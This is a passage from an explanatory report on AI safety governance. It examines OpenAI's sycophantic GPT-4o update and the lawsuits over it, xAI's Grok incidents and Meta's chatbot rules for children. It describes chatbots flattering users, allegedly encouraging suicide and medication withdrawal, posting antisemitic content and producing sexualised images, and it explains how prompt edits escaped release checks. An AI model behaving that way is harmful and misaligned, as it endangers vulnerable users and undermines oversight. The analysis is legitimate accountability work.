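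There is less evidence that the balance of power changed. Writing seven months after the rollback, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe better tests and a safer model, but no launch delayed by a tester's objection. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again and would soon allow erotic conversations for adults. That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, the kind of measure that had favoured HH.

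In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research and put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. According to Stan, it was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed them under a research leader. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* presents both the argument that safety staff who work alongside researchers can catch a problem before it is built into the model and the argument that an independent team is a stronger counterweight. In April 2025, closer contact between safety staff and researchers might have led someone to question the thumbs-up signal while the model was still in training. It would have helped less with the launch decision, because the testers had already spotted the problem but lacked the power to act on it.

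GPT-4o itself stayed in the ChatGPT app until 13 February 2026, about six months after it had stopped being the default.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Many users and bereaved families have sued OpenAI over conversations with GPT-4o. Most of their allegations concern the model in general, not the few days when HH was in use. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites a conversation on 28 March 2025, four weeks before the update, in which the chatbot allegedly posed as God to a man in a manic episode. He later attempted suicide and survived. In a complaint published by Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, dates his delusions to May 2025, after the rollback. If these accounts are accurate, withdrawing HH did not solve the problem.

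The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent on it and encouraged him. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that they also claim OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. If that is true, the monitoring worked, but nobody acted on what it found. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

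A later suit resembles the invented update in the first section, which encouraged patients to stop taking their medicine. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. She died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed the model from the app. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents base their case partly on OpenAI's Model Spec, which let users override its guidance on medical advice but not its rule against reproducing copyrighted text. OpenAI's spokesman called the death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the company had since discontinued the model.

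A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of the suits in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026), and the number had reached at least 18 by June. Florida also sued in June, and its attorney general accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, citing the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

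To win, the private plaintiffs will generally have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, which is difficult when a person was already ill. OpenAI's decision to withdraw HH within days also weakens the claim that it chose flattery deliberately. But the suits may produce evidence that the company has not published, such as internal messages from April 2025 that could show how clearly Model Behavior described the problem and who decided to go ahead with the release.

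### The five questions

1. Who could stop the release? Someone at OpenAI could, but neither the company nor the Times has named that person. Turley oversaw the update. Model Behavior was consulted and had no veto. The formal safety tests could block a launch, but none of them covered sycophancy.

2. What evidence counted? Test scores and A/B results decided the matter. The testers' impressions reached the people deciding and carried less weight because no measurement supported them.

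3. Who could override the objection, and did anyone record it? OpenAI has acknowledged that it knew of the testers' doubts and chose to launch. It published its reasons a week later, without the name of whoever made the choice.

4. Who could act after release, and how fast? Staff changed the system prompt about three days after the rollout began and completed the rollback about two days later. It took until August for OpenAI to replace GPT-4o as the default with a less sycophantic model.

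5. What did the public learn? OpenAI gave users little notice of what was in the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and Altman said on the day that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The company's explanation a week later disclosed the testers' doubts. The Slack channel and the faults of the version that OpenAI restored came out in more detail in November, when employees spoke to reporters.

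## Grok: a chatbot that posts in public with little review

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Its chatbot, Grok, has an app much like ChatGPT's and also an account on X, formerly Twitter. Anyone on X can ask the account a question, and Grok posts the answer publicly without a person reading it first. xAI merged with X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026, and the AI arm is now called SpaceXAI.

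A bad answer from Grok's account can reach thousands of people before anyone at xAI knows about it, whereas usually only the person GPT-4o flattered saw its reply. One advantage of posting in public is that strangers notice faults that would stay hidden in private chats, and they noticed several serious ones between May 2025 and January 2026.

### The "white genocide" replies

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Gizmodo, xAI said on Thursday night that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the account's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday. xAI said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its internal policies.

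xAI did not name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that it also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. The company had corrected the prompt by the time it explained itself, so the fault lasted less than two days.

If the edit was unauthorised, xAI had a rule against it, and someone with access to the prompt was able to ignore that rule. Three months earlier, in February 2025, an employee's edit had led Grok to block results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI reversed that edit after users noticed, but one person could still change what Grok told the public three months later. Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) reports that a senior colleague publicly blamed the February employee's previous employer.

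### Why a prompt edit can escape a release gate

A chatbot's reply depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training, and on the text the software sends to the model each time. For Grok's account on X, that text includes the system prompt and the post it is answering. Companies tend to build release gates around the weights. A new model has a name and a launch date, so somebody has to schedule tests for it. A prompt edit has no name or launch date to trigger new tests, so the model keeps its old test scores even though they describe its behaviour under the old instructions.

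A safety check that depends on dangerous capabilities, like the one in OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, would also miss such an edit, because a sentence about South Africa doesn't increase a model's capabilities.

Companies also have a good reason to keep prompt edits quick. OpenAI used one on a Sunday night to limit the damage from an update that made its model flatter users, and a week of review would have made the edit too late to help. One solution is to let staff restore an earlier, tested prompt at any time but require a check on new wording.

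The check would take minutes if it were automated. Suppose the May edit made Grok mention South Africa in 5% of its answers to unrelated questions (an invented figure). If the test put 100 ordinary questions to the edited version, the chance that no answer mentioned South Africa would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The test would be much less useful against instructions that cause trouble only when Grok replies to a certain kind of post, a problem xAI had two months later.

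### Sixteen hours in July

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated Grok's published instructions, telling the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July Grok's account praised Hitler, adopted the name "MechaHitler" and complained about "radical leftists with Ashkenazi surnames".

xAI blamed a different change. It said that an update to "an upstream code path" had gone live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and brought back instructions that the company no longer meant to use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of them told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that the update made Grok draw on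 existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. A hateful thread could therefore shape the answer that Grok posted beneath it.

The update was live for 16 hours. On Tuesday evening, xAI stopped the account from replying, although people could still use Grok privately. The company later removed the old code.

On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post that Maginative reproduced, he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the trained model that receives the prompt. If Musk was right, deleting some old instructions would not have fixed the problem. His post also raises a question about any review of prompt edits, because it is hard to see which employee could have refused an edit from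 the owner.

Devin Kim, an engineer who led a team at xAI until September 2025, gives another version in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), a lawsuit over his dismissal. He alleges that the posts resulted from clumsy instructions meant to overcome a possible bias in Grok 4, which Musk released on 9 July. Kim says he had warned that Grok favoured some racial groups over others. He also says that Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder he reported to, resisted guardrails for Grok 4 against his advice. No court has tested these claims. Kim and xAI agree that written instructions set off the posts, but they disagree about whether anyone at the company wanted those instructions in force.

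### Undressing photographs of real people

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, dates the launch to 29 December. Users asked Grok to show women, and sometimes children, in tiny bikinis or sexual poses, and it posted the results. xAI had launched this feature deliberately, whereas the May edit was unauthorised.

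The best-documented count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok generated on X in the first 11 days and sorted them with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which suggests a total of about 23,000.

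The sample is large enough that the sampling error on the 3 million figure is only about 1% either way. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, so its margin is closer to 20%, or a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The classification is a bigger source of doubt. CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photographs or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so 3 million is not a count of real people undressed against their will. The New York Times' estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images is compatible with CCDH's because it covers only images of women and a shorter period of nine days.

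On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. On 14 January, sixteen days after the launch, it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still online.

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. X's usual filter compares uploads with a database of known illegal images, so it can't catch newly generated ones. Two people told the reporters that the safety teams had trouble working out which xAI team to contact. Another person, who worked on the image generator, had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring of 2025 and estimated that Grok complied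 about 90% of the time. In June, a post about the practice drew more than 27 million views.

Meanwhile Musk was promoting a new measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. Despite the scandal, Grok's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. A safety team that wanted to withdraw the tool would have been asking the company to give up its best growth in months, though the growth doesn't prove that anyone at xAI welcomed the images.

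### How xAI's promises held up

After the May edit, xAI said in a statement reproduced by IT-Online that it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra review and round-the-clock monitoring. Its first response to the July posts included a promise to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

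| Promise | Made in | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publish system prompts | May 2025 | The "politically incorrect" line was public before the July posts, but the old instructions that xAI blamed came in through other code |
| Stop employees changing the prompt without review | May 2025 | The July fault came from a code update |
| Monitor Grok round the clock | May 2025 | The July update stayed live for 16 hours |
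| Block hate speech before Grok posts it | July 2025 | The image scandal involved a different harm and is no test of this promise |
| Remove the old code and rebuild the system | July 2025 | The image scandal is no test of this either |
| Stop edits that show real people in revealing clothing | January 2026 | The separate Grok app reportedly went on making them |

Publishing the instructions on GitHub let outsiders read one of the new ones before the July posts, but they had no power to stop a release. xAI's first statement in July thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find problems quickly. That suggests the public noticed the posts before the monitoring staff did, or at least before anyone with the power to stop the account acted.

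Reviewers may have approved the July code without realising what it would do to Grok's instructions, or the extra review may have covered only edits to the prompt itself. To catch both the May and July faults, a review would have to test the complete text that reaches the model, whichever file it comes from.

The January limits were incomplete from the start. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the standalone app could reportedly still undress people after X restricted the feature. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same for users in the United States, since xAI had promised to block such images only where they were illegal.

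### The safety staff and their standing

Kim has made the most specific criticism of any named insider. He says that from December 2024 he complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that safety had too few resources. In July 2025 he proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Ba responded to such warnings by saying "AI safety is useless" and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026).

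Ba led both research and safety at xAI until he left in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). When a researcher wanted to launch and a safety engineer wanted to wait, the dispute therefore went to him. If Kim's account is accurate, he would usually have sided with the researcher.

Three other senior leaders, whose work covered product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, had already announced their departures in early December 2025, a few weeks before the image tool reached X. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen and reports that none of them gave a reason, so their departures are not good evidence of a protest. Still, xAI launched a risky feature soon after losing the people most likely to object to it.

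The harsher descriptions come from anonymous sources. Two of them told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals such as OpenAI. That team dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, and the count excludes safety staff at X. The team was still very small for a chatbot with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, an estimate cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

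Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that two former employees gave The Verge an even bleaker account. One called safety a "dead org at xAI", and the other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The second claim is better read as a judgement about how little influence the staff had. It can't be literally true, because xAI had published model cards and Mu, when he left, described several rounds of safety training. After the image scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one to build software that detects abuse and threats to children.

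xAI also had a risk policy on paper. Its 2025 risk management framework provides for "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. These examples don't include antisemitic posts or sexualised photographs. Risk owners also can't stop a launch unless the company separately gives them that power.

### What Musk said about safety

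Accounts of Musk's role conflict. One of The Verge's sources said Musk was deliberately making the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Kim, by contrast, says Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models, but Ba ignored Musk's instructions. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid tests that European law required, until Musk intervened.

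These accounts can be reconciled. Companies use the word "safety" for both bioweapons tests and limits on offensive or sexual content, and Musk may have wanted the tests but fewer of the limits. He was involved in details. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of his children, said he had shown her messages telling xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unapologetically blunt. She was a target of the sexualised images and was in a custody dispute with him, so she is not a neutral witness.

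Musk rejected much of the criticism. In January 2026 he said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said the chatbot would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts had unexpected results, "we fix the bug immediately". By denying only naked images, Musk didn't answer CCDH, whose category of sexualised images was broader than nudity. His hacking explanation is even less convincing, because users had got these pictures by asking for them in plain words. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that X's safety account put the responsibility on users and warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On the staff departures, Musk said xAI had parted with some people in a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", according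 to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

Musk testified about safety in April 2026 as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. A jury rejected the suit the following month. He argued that people who build very powerful AI must be free of any need to make a profit, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He avoided elaborating because SpaceX was in the quiet period before its initial public offering. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* also reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?", although xAI publishes such cards itself.

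When Savitt suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material, Musk said that reading such things doesn't make a person racist or sexist. The comparison is weak for a chatbot because training makes a model more likely to write text that resembles its training data, unless later training or instructions prevent it. Nine months earlier, Musk himself had blamed "garbage" in the foundation model.

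### What regulators did

The European Commission began investigating X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed Grok's risks and submitted a specific report before adding Grok's functions, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. It can impose interim measures during the inquiry. It had already asked X about Grok's antisemitic posts in September 2025, according to the Cypriot news site Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. The €120 million fine X received in December 2025 concerned advertising, data access and interface design, not the images.

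Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026. That week, an EU ban took effect on AI tools that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. European lawmakers acted after the outrage over Grok, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

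In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom also began investigating X in January. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had met its duties on illegal content, but it had not yet issued a provisional view. The law allowed Ofcom to investigate Grok's account on X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app.

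Ofcom had no clear legal power over the Grok app, but it won changes that X's safety staff had failed to get despite months of warnings. After Ofcom contacted xAI in January, the company blocked people from using the app to make or view images of real people in revealing clothing. It later stopped users in Britain from generating pornographic images or having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots, which are characters designed for flirtatious conversation. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* noted that Reuters had nevertheless found Grok producing sexualised images even when users said that the subjects hadn't consented.

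California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026. The state, like regulators in Britain and the EU, is concerned that the feature appears to have broken laws against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

### The five questions

1. Who could stop the release? Musk could have stopped any of these changes, and Ba had authority over both research and safety. Nobody has described a release of Grok that the safety staff held up. X's safety teams had at most a right to be consulted, and sometimes didn't know whom at xAI to consult.

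2. What evidence counted? Public complaints preceded the corrections in May and July, and regulators' pressure preceded some of the limits on images. Internal warnings about sexualised images had less effect, even though they described the harm fairly precisely.

3. Who could override the objection, and did anyone record it? Kim alleges that Ba rejected his objections. xAI has published no decision explaining why it launched the image tool despite the warnings from X's staff.

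4. Who could act after release, and how fast? xAI could silence Grok's account at once, but took about 16 hours to do so in July. X needed 11 days to put the image tool behind a paywall and 16 to announce a block on sexualised edits of real people.

5. What did the public learn? xAI published its prompts and gave short technical explanations in May and July, without naming anyone responsible. The warnings from X's safety teams and the size of xAI's own team became public through unnamed sources. X's official risk reports, where a European reader might have looked first, had not assessed Grok at all.

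## Meta's written rules for what its chatbots could say to children

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had more of a safety process for its chatbots than xAI had for Grok. Senior staff had approved written rules on what the chatbots could say. In August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported that these rules allowed the chatbots to flirt with children. Five months later, a lawsuit made public internal messages in which Meta's child-safety staff had argued against parts of the plan for romantic chatbots.

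### The Content Risk Standards

The rules were in a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors were supposed to use it to decide which replies were acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters report carried by Global News. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

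The standards allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child. They also allowed it to praise a child's looks, and one example involved an eight-year-old. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but Facebook and Instagram don't admit anyone under 13, so this limit didn't cover the teenagers who were allowed to use them.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said banned sexualised role play between adults and minors. He admitted that Meta had enforced that ban inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the new version, so outsiders could not verify the changes.

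Senator Ed Markey, who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, wrote to the company that such an error was "inexplicable". One possible explanation is that some reviewers relied on another to read the draft closely. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a bad passage in a 200-page draft. If they all read it independently, the chance that all four miss it is 1 in 16. But if three of them skim because they trust the ethicist to have read it closely, the chance is nearer to 1 in 2.

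Still, the passage included a worked example about an eight-year-old, which is hard to write by accident. The drafters were careful elsewhere. They barred Meta AI, the company's general assistant, from giving definitive medical or legal advice, and they chose a harmless picture for it to offer anyone who asked for a topless image of a famous singer.

### What "acceptable" does in training

The standards set the outer limit of what a chatbot could say and, according to the document, did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies. Social media companies are used to writing such rules because they must decide which users' posts to tolerate. Evelyn Douek, who studies tech companies' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it. When a company applies such a rule to its own chatbot, it is deciding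 what its product may do.

Behaviour that the rules merely permit can also become a chatbot's normal behaviour. As an invented example, suppose training scores each reply by how much users like it and subtracts 1 if a contractor marks it as a violation. When a teenager writes something flirtatious, a flirtatious answer scores 0.9 with users and a friendly change of subject scores 0.6. If flirting with minors counts as a violation, the flirtatious answer's score drops to −0.1 and training favours the change of subject. If it counts as acceptable, training favours the flirtatious answer.

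The contractor applied the rules correctly in both cases. A tester who checked the finished chatbot against the same rules would find nothing wrong, and a release review based on that test would approve it.

### What safety staff advised about AI companions

In early 2024, Meta released AI companions, chatbot characters for ongoing personal conversation, some of them romantic. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who was suing Meta over harm to children, obtained employees' messages about the companions, and the court filing containing the messages became public on 26 January 2026. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters report, describes the messages.

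In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults have romantic AI companions portrayed as under 18. He wrote that such a product was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

The next month, an employee whose name is redacted in the court papers passed on the views of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to allow adults racier conversations, and to present the policy in terms of choice and "non-censorship".

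In March two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that they had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The employees also mentioned that staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

| Issue | Position of safety or other staff | Decision that employees reported |
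|---|---|---|
| Adults' romantic chats with characters portrayed as under 18 | Sinha and Davis wanted to block them | Zuckerberg wanted to block them too |
| Explicit chats with minors | Safety staff warned that the companions were capable of them | Block them for at least younger teenagers |
| Romantic chats with minors | The state says integrity staff, who deal with harmful content, recommended limits | Staff were building such chatbots in March 2024 |
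| A parental off switch | Employees pushed hard for one | Zuckerberg rejected it |

Nick Clegg, one of Meta's most senior executives and its head of global policy until early 2025, was also uneasy. In an email, he suggested that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". The criticism has some merit, because the state chose the extracts to win a case and they include nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself. Stone also pointed out that even these extracts show Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chats with younger users and on under-18 characters, and the table supports both claims.

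His published reply didn't address the off switch. Refusing to add one is hard to defend as a matter of choice, since an off switch would have given parents a choice they didn't have. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* draws the same contrast between Zuckerberg's opposition to explicit chats with minors and his rejection of parental controls.

The employee who used the phrase "Mark decision" was reporting what the AI group's leaders said the chief executive had decided. Unlike Mira Murati at OpenAI, most staff are too junior to check such a claim, so a product team can end an argument by saying the chief executive has decided.

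Even the limits that Zuckerberg reportedly supported did not work. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and would engage in sexual role play with users of all ages. Sinha and Davis had apparently won the argument over underage characters a year earlier, but enforcing that decision depended on Meta's filters and tests, which did not keep such characters out.

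Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions in January 2026, until it had built a new version. It announced this about a week before the messages became public and two weeks before the trial began. The restriction was broader than the off switch employees had asked for in 2024. The timing suggests that outside pressure influenced the decision more than the employees' advice did, though Meta did not say so.

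### What the New Mexico court decided

Torrez had filed his suit in December 2023, before Meta released the companions, and it was mainly about Facebook and Instagram. State investigators had posed as children on the platforms and recorded the sexual approaches they received. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had made misleading statements about safety and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). Meta's lawyers had argued that the company disclosed the risks and worked to remove harmful material. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

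Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part of the case without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating young people. KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reported that Meta's 2025 profit was about $60 billion and that investors largely ignored the judgments.

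Chatbots take up only four of the 201 numbered paragraphs in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Judge Biedscheid observed that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get round its age checks, yet professed "exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He held that a company should expect such misuse. He ordered Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

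The judgment makes no finding on the staff messages or on Zuckerberg's decisions, so the account of who overruled whom still rests on the state's filing. Meta said it would appeal (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). The order lasts five years, and that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. PBS noted that the new safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline for introducing them.

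Someone at Meta will also have to decide what "romantic" means. A contractor who rates replies needs to know whether a chatbot may help a 15-year-old write a love poem or advise her on leaving a controlling boyfriend. A court can forbid an outcome, but the company still has to write the examples, as Meta did in its Content Risk Standards.

The state had wanted a child safety monitor to oversee that kind of work. According to Fortune (2026), the monitor would have been able to investigate Meta's internal systems, receive confidential reports from employees and publish regular reports. Safety staff who were overruled on parental controls could then have taken their concerns to someone outside the company. Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure or by what standard. He compared the proposal to a pollution inspector who chooses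 which pollutants to test for, sets the permitted levels and can make the factory produce something else. He left open appointing a monitor later for a specific requirement that keeps causing disputes.

Other cases against Meta are about its social media features more than its chatbots. A federal trial involving 29 states was due to begin in Oakland in August 2026, and the trial in a case brought by Tennessee had started in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Torrez was also working with New Mexico's lawmakers on two child-safety bills that would cover AI and chatbots.

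### Automating the risk reviews

While the chatbot standards were still private, Meta was changing how it reviewed new features across all its platforms. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an investigation for the American broadcaster NPR, reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously checked almost every new feature for threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content. Product teams could not send an update to billions of users without the reviewers' approval.

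Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request this. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was also about who decides whether a release needs a review.

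Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", which it audited, and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues". But internal documents showed that it was also considering automation for youth risk and AI safety, which are not obviously low-risk. Decisions about users in the European Union were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

Current and former staff objected to faster launches with less internal opposition. A former executive said that launching more things with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" would create higher risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta evaluates them on how quickly they launch products, not mainly on privacy. He had seen earlier self-assessments become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. A current employee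 close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible".

Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, argued reasonably that automation could cut duplicated effort, provided that humans checked it. If reviewers spend most of their week approving minor changes, such as the colour of a button, they have less time to review a chatbot that talks to children. Krieger himself accepted that the process could be streamlined.

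Much then depends on the audits. Suppose Meta launches 900 features through the automated system in a month, 9 of them have a serious fault, and auditors examine a random 5%. The chance that they miss all 9 is 0.95^9, or about 63%. The auditors would do better by concentrating on features for teenagers, but an audit after launch finds a fault only once people are already using the feature.

If the written standard allows a chatbot to flirt with a 14-year-old, an automated reviewer that applies the standard faithfully will approve the chatbot every time, while a person might refuse. However, there is no evidence that the new system ever handled the chatbot rules, and people approved those rules. The Content Risk Standards are therefore an awkward case for critics of automation, because human review at Meta had already failed in the way they feared automated review would.

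### Signing a rule and being free to write another

Sign-off is only as good as the requirements behind it, and the Content Risk Standards raise the question of who writes those requirements. Safety staff are independent in this sense if they can change a rule they think is wrong without first persuading the people who want to launch the product.

Because the document is so long, the power to sign or refuse it is a weak substitute for the power to remove single lines. A reviewer might object to one line in a 200-page draft that also contains the bans on hate speech and reckless medical advice that the chatbots need. If she can only sign or refuse, her refusal holds up the whole draft, and her colleagues will reasonably ask whether one line is worth the delay. She will probably sign and attach a comment. If she can strike out the line and let the rest take effect, the product team has to argue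 for putting it back.

Each person who signed may also have considered a narrower question than an outsider assumes. A lawyer checks whether a rule exposes the company to a lawsuit, and an engineer checks whether contractors can apply it consistently. Both can honestly approve a rule they wouldn't want for their own children. An ethicist is supposed to ask whether the rule is right, but if the chief executive has already called for a less restrictive policy, she may only be confirming that the draft carries out his decision. Reuters does not report what the chief ethicist thought of the passages on children, or whether anyone asked for changes before signing.

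Independent rule-writers can also do harm. They aren't held responsible for a dull product, so they may restrict too much. A blanket ban on romantic subjects, for example, could leave a frightened teenager without advice about a violent boyfriend. That risk is a reason to let the product team appeal a rule, but not to let it write the rule, because in an appeal somebody senior has to choose between two named positions. At Meta, Sinha's and Davis's positions are on record, but the public knows Zuckerberg's only through other people's notes.

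### The five questions

1. Who could stop the release? Zuckerberg could, and employees treated his reported decisions as final. Safety staff had a right to be consulted at most. The people who approved the standards might have been able to withhold their signatures, but nobody has described a case in which one of them did. In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, which ETV Bharat reported as the company's decision, with no account of the safety team's part.

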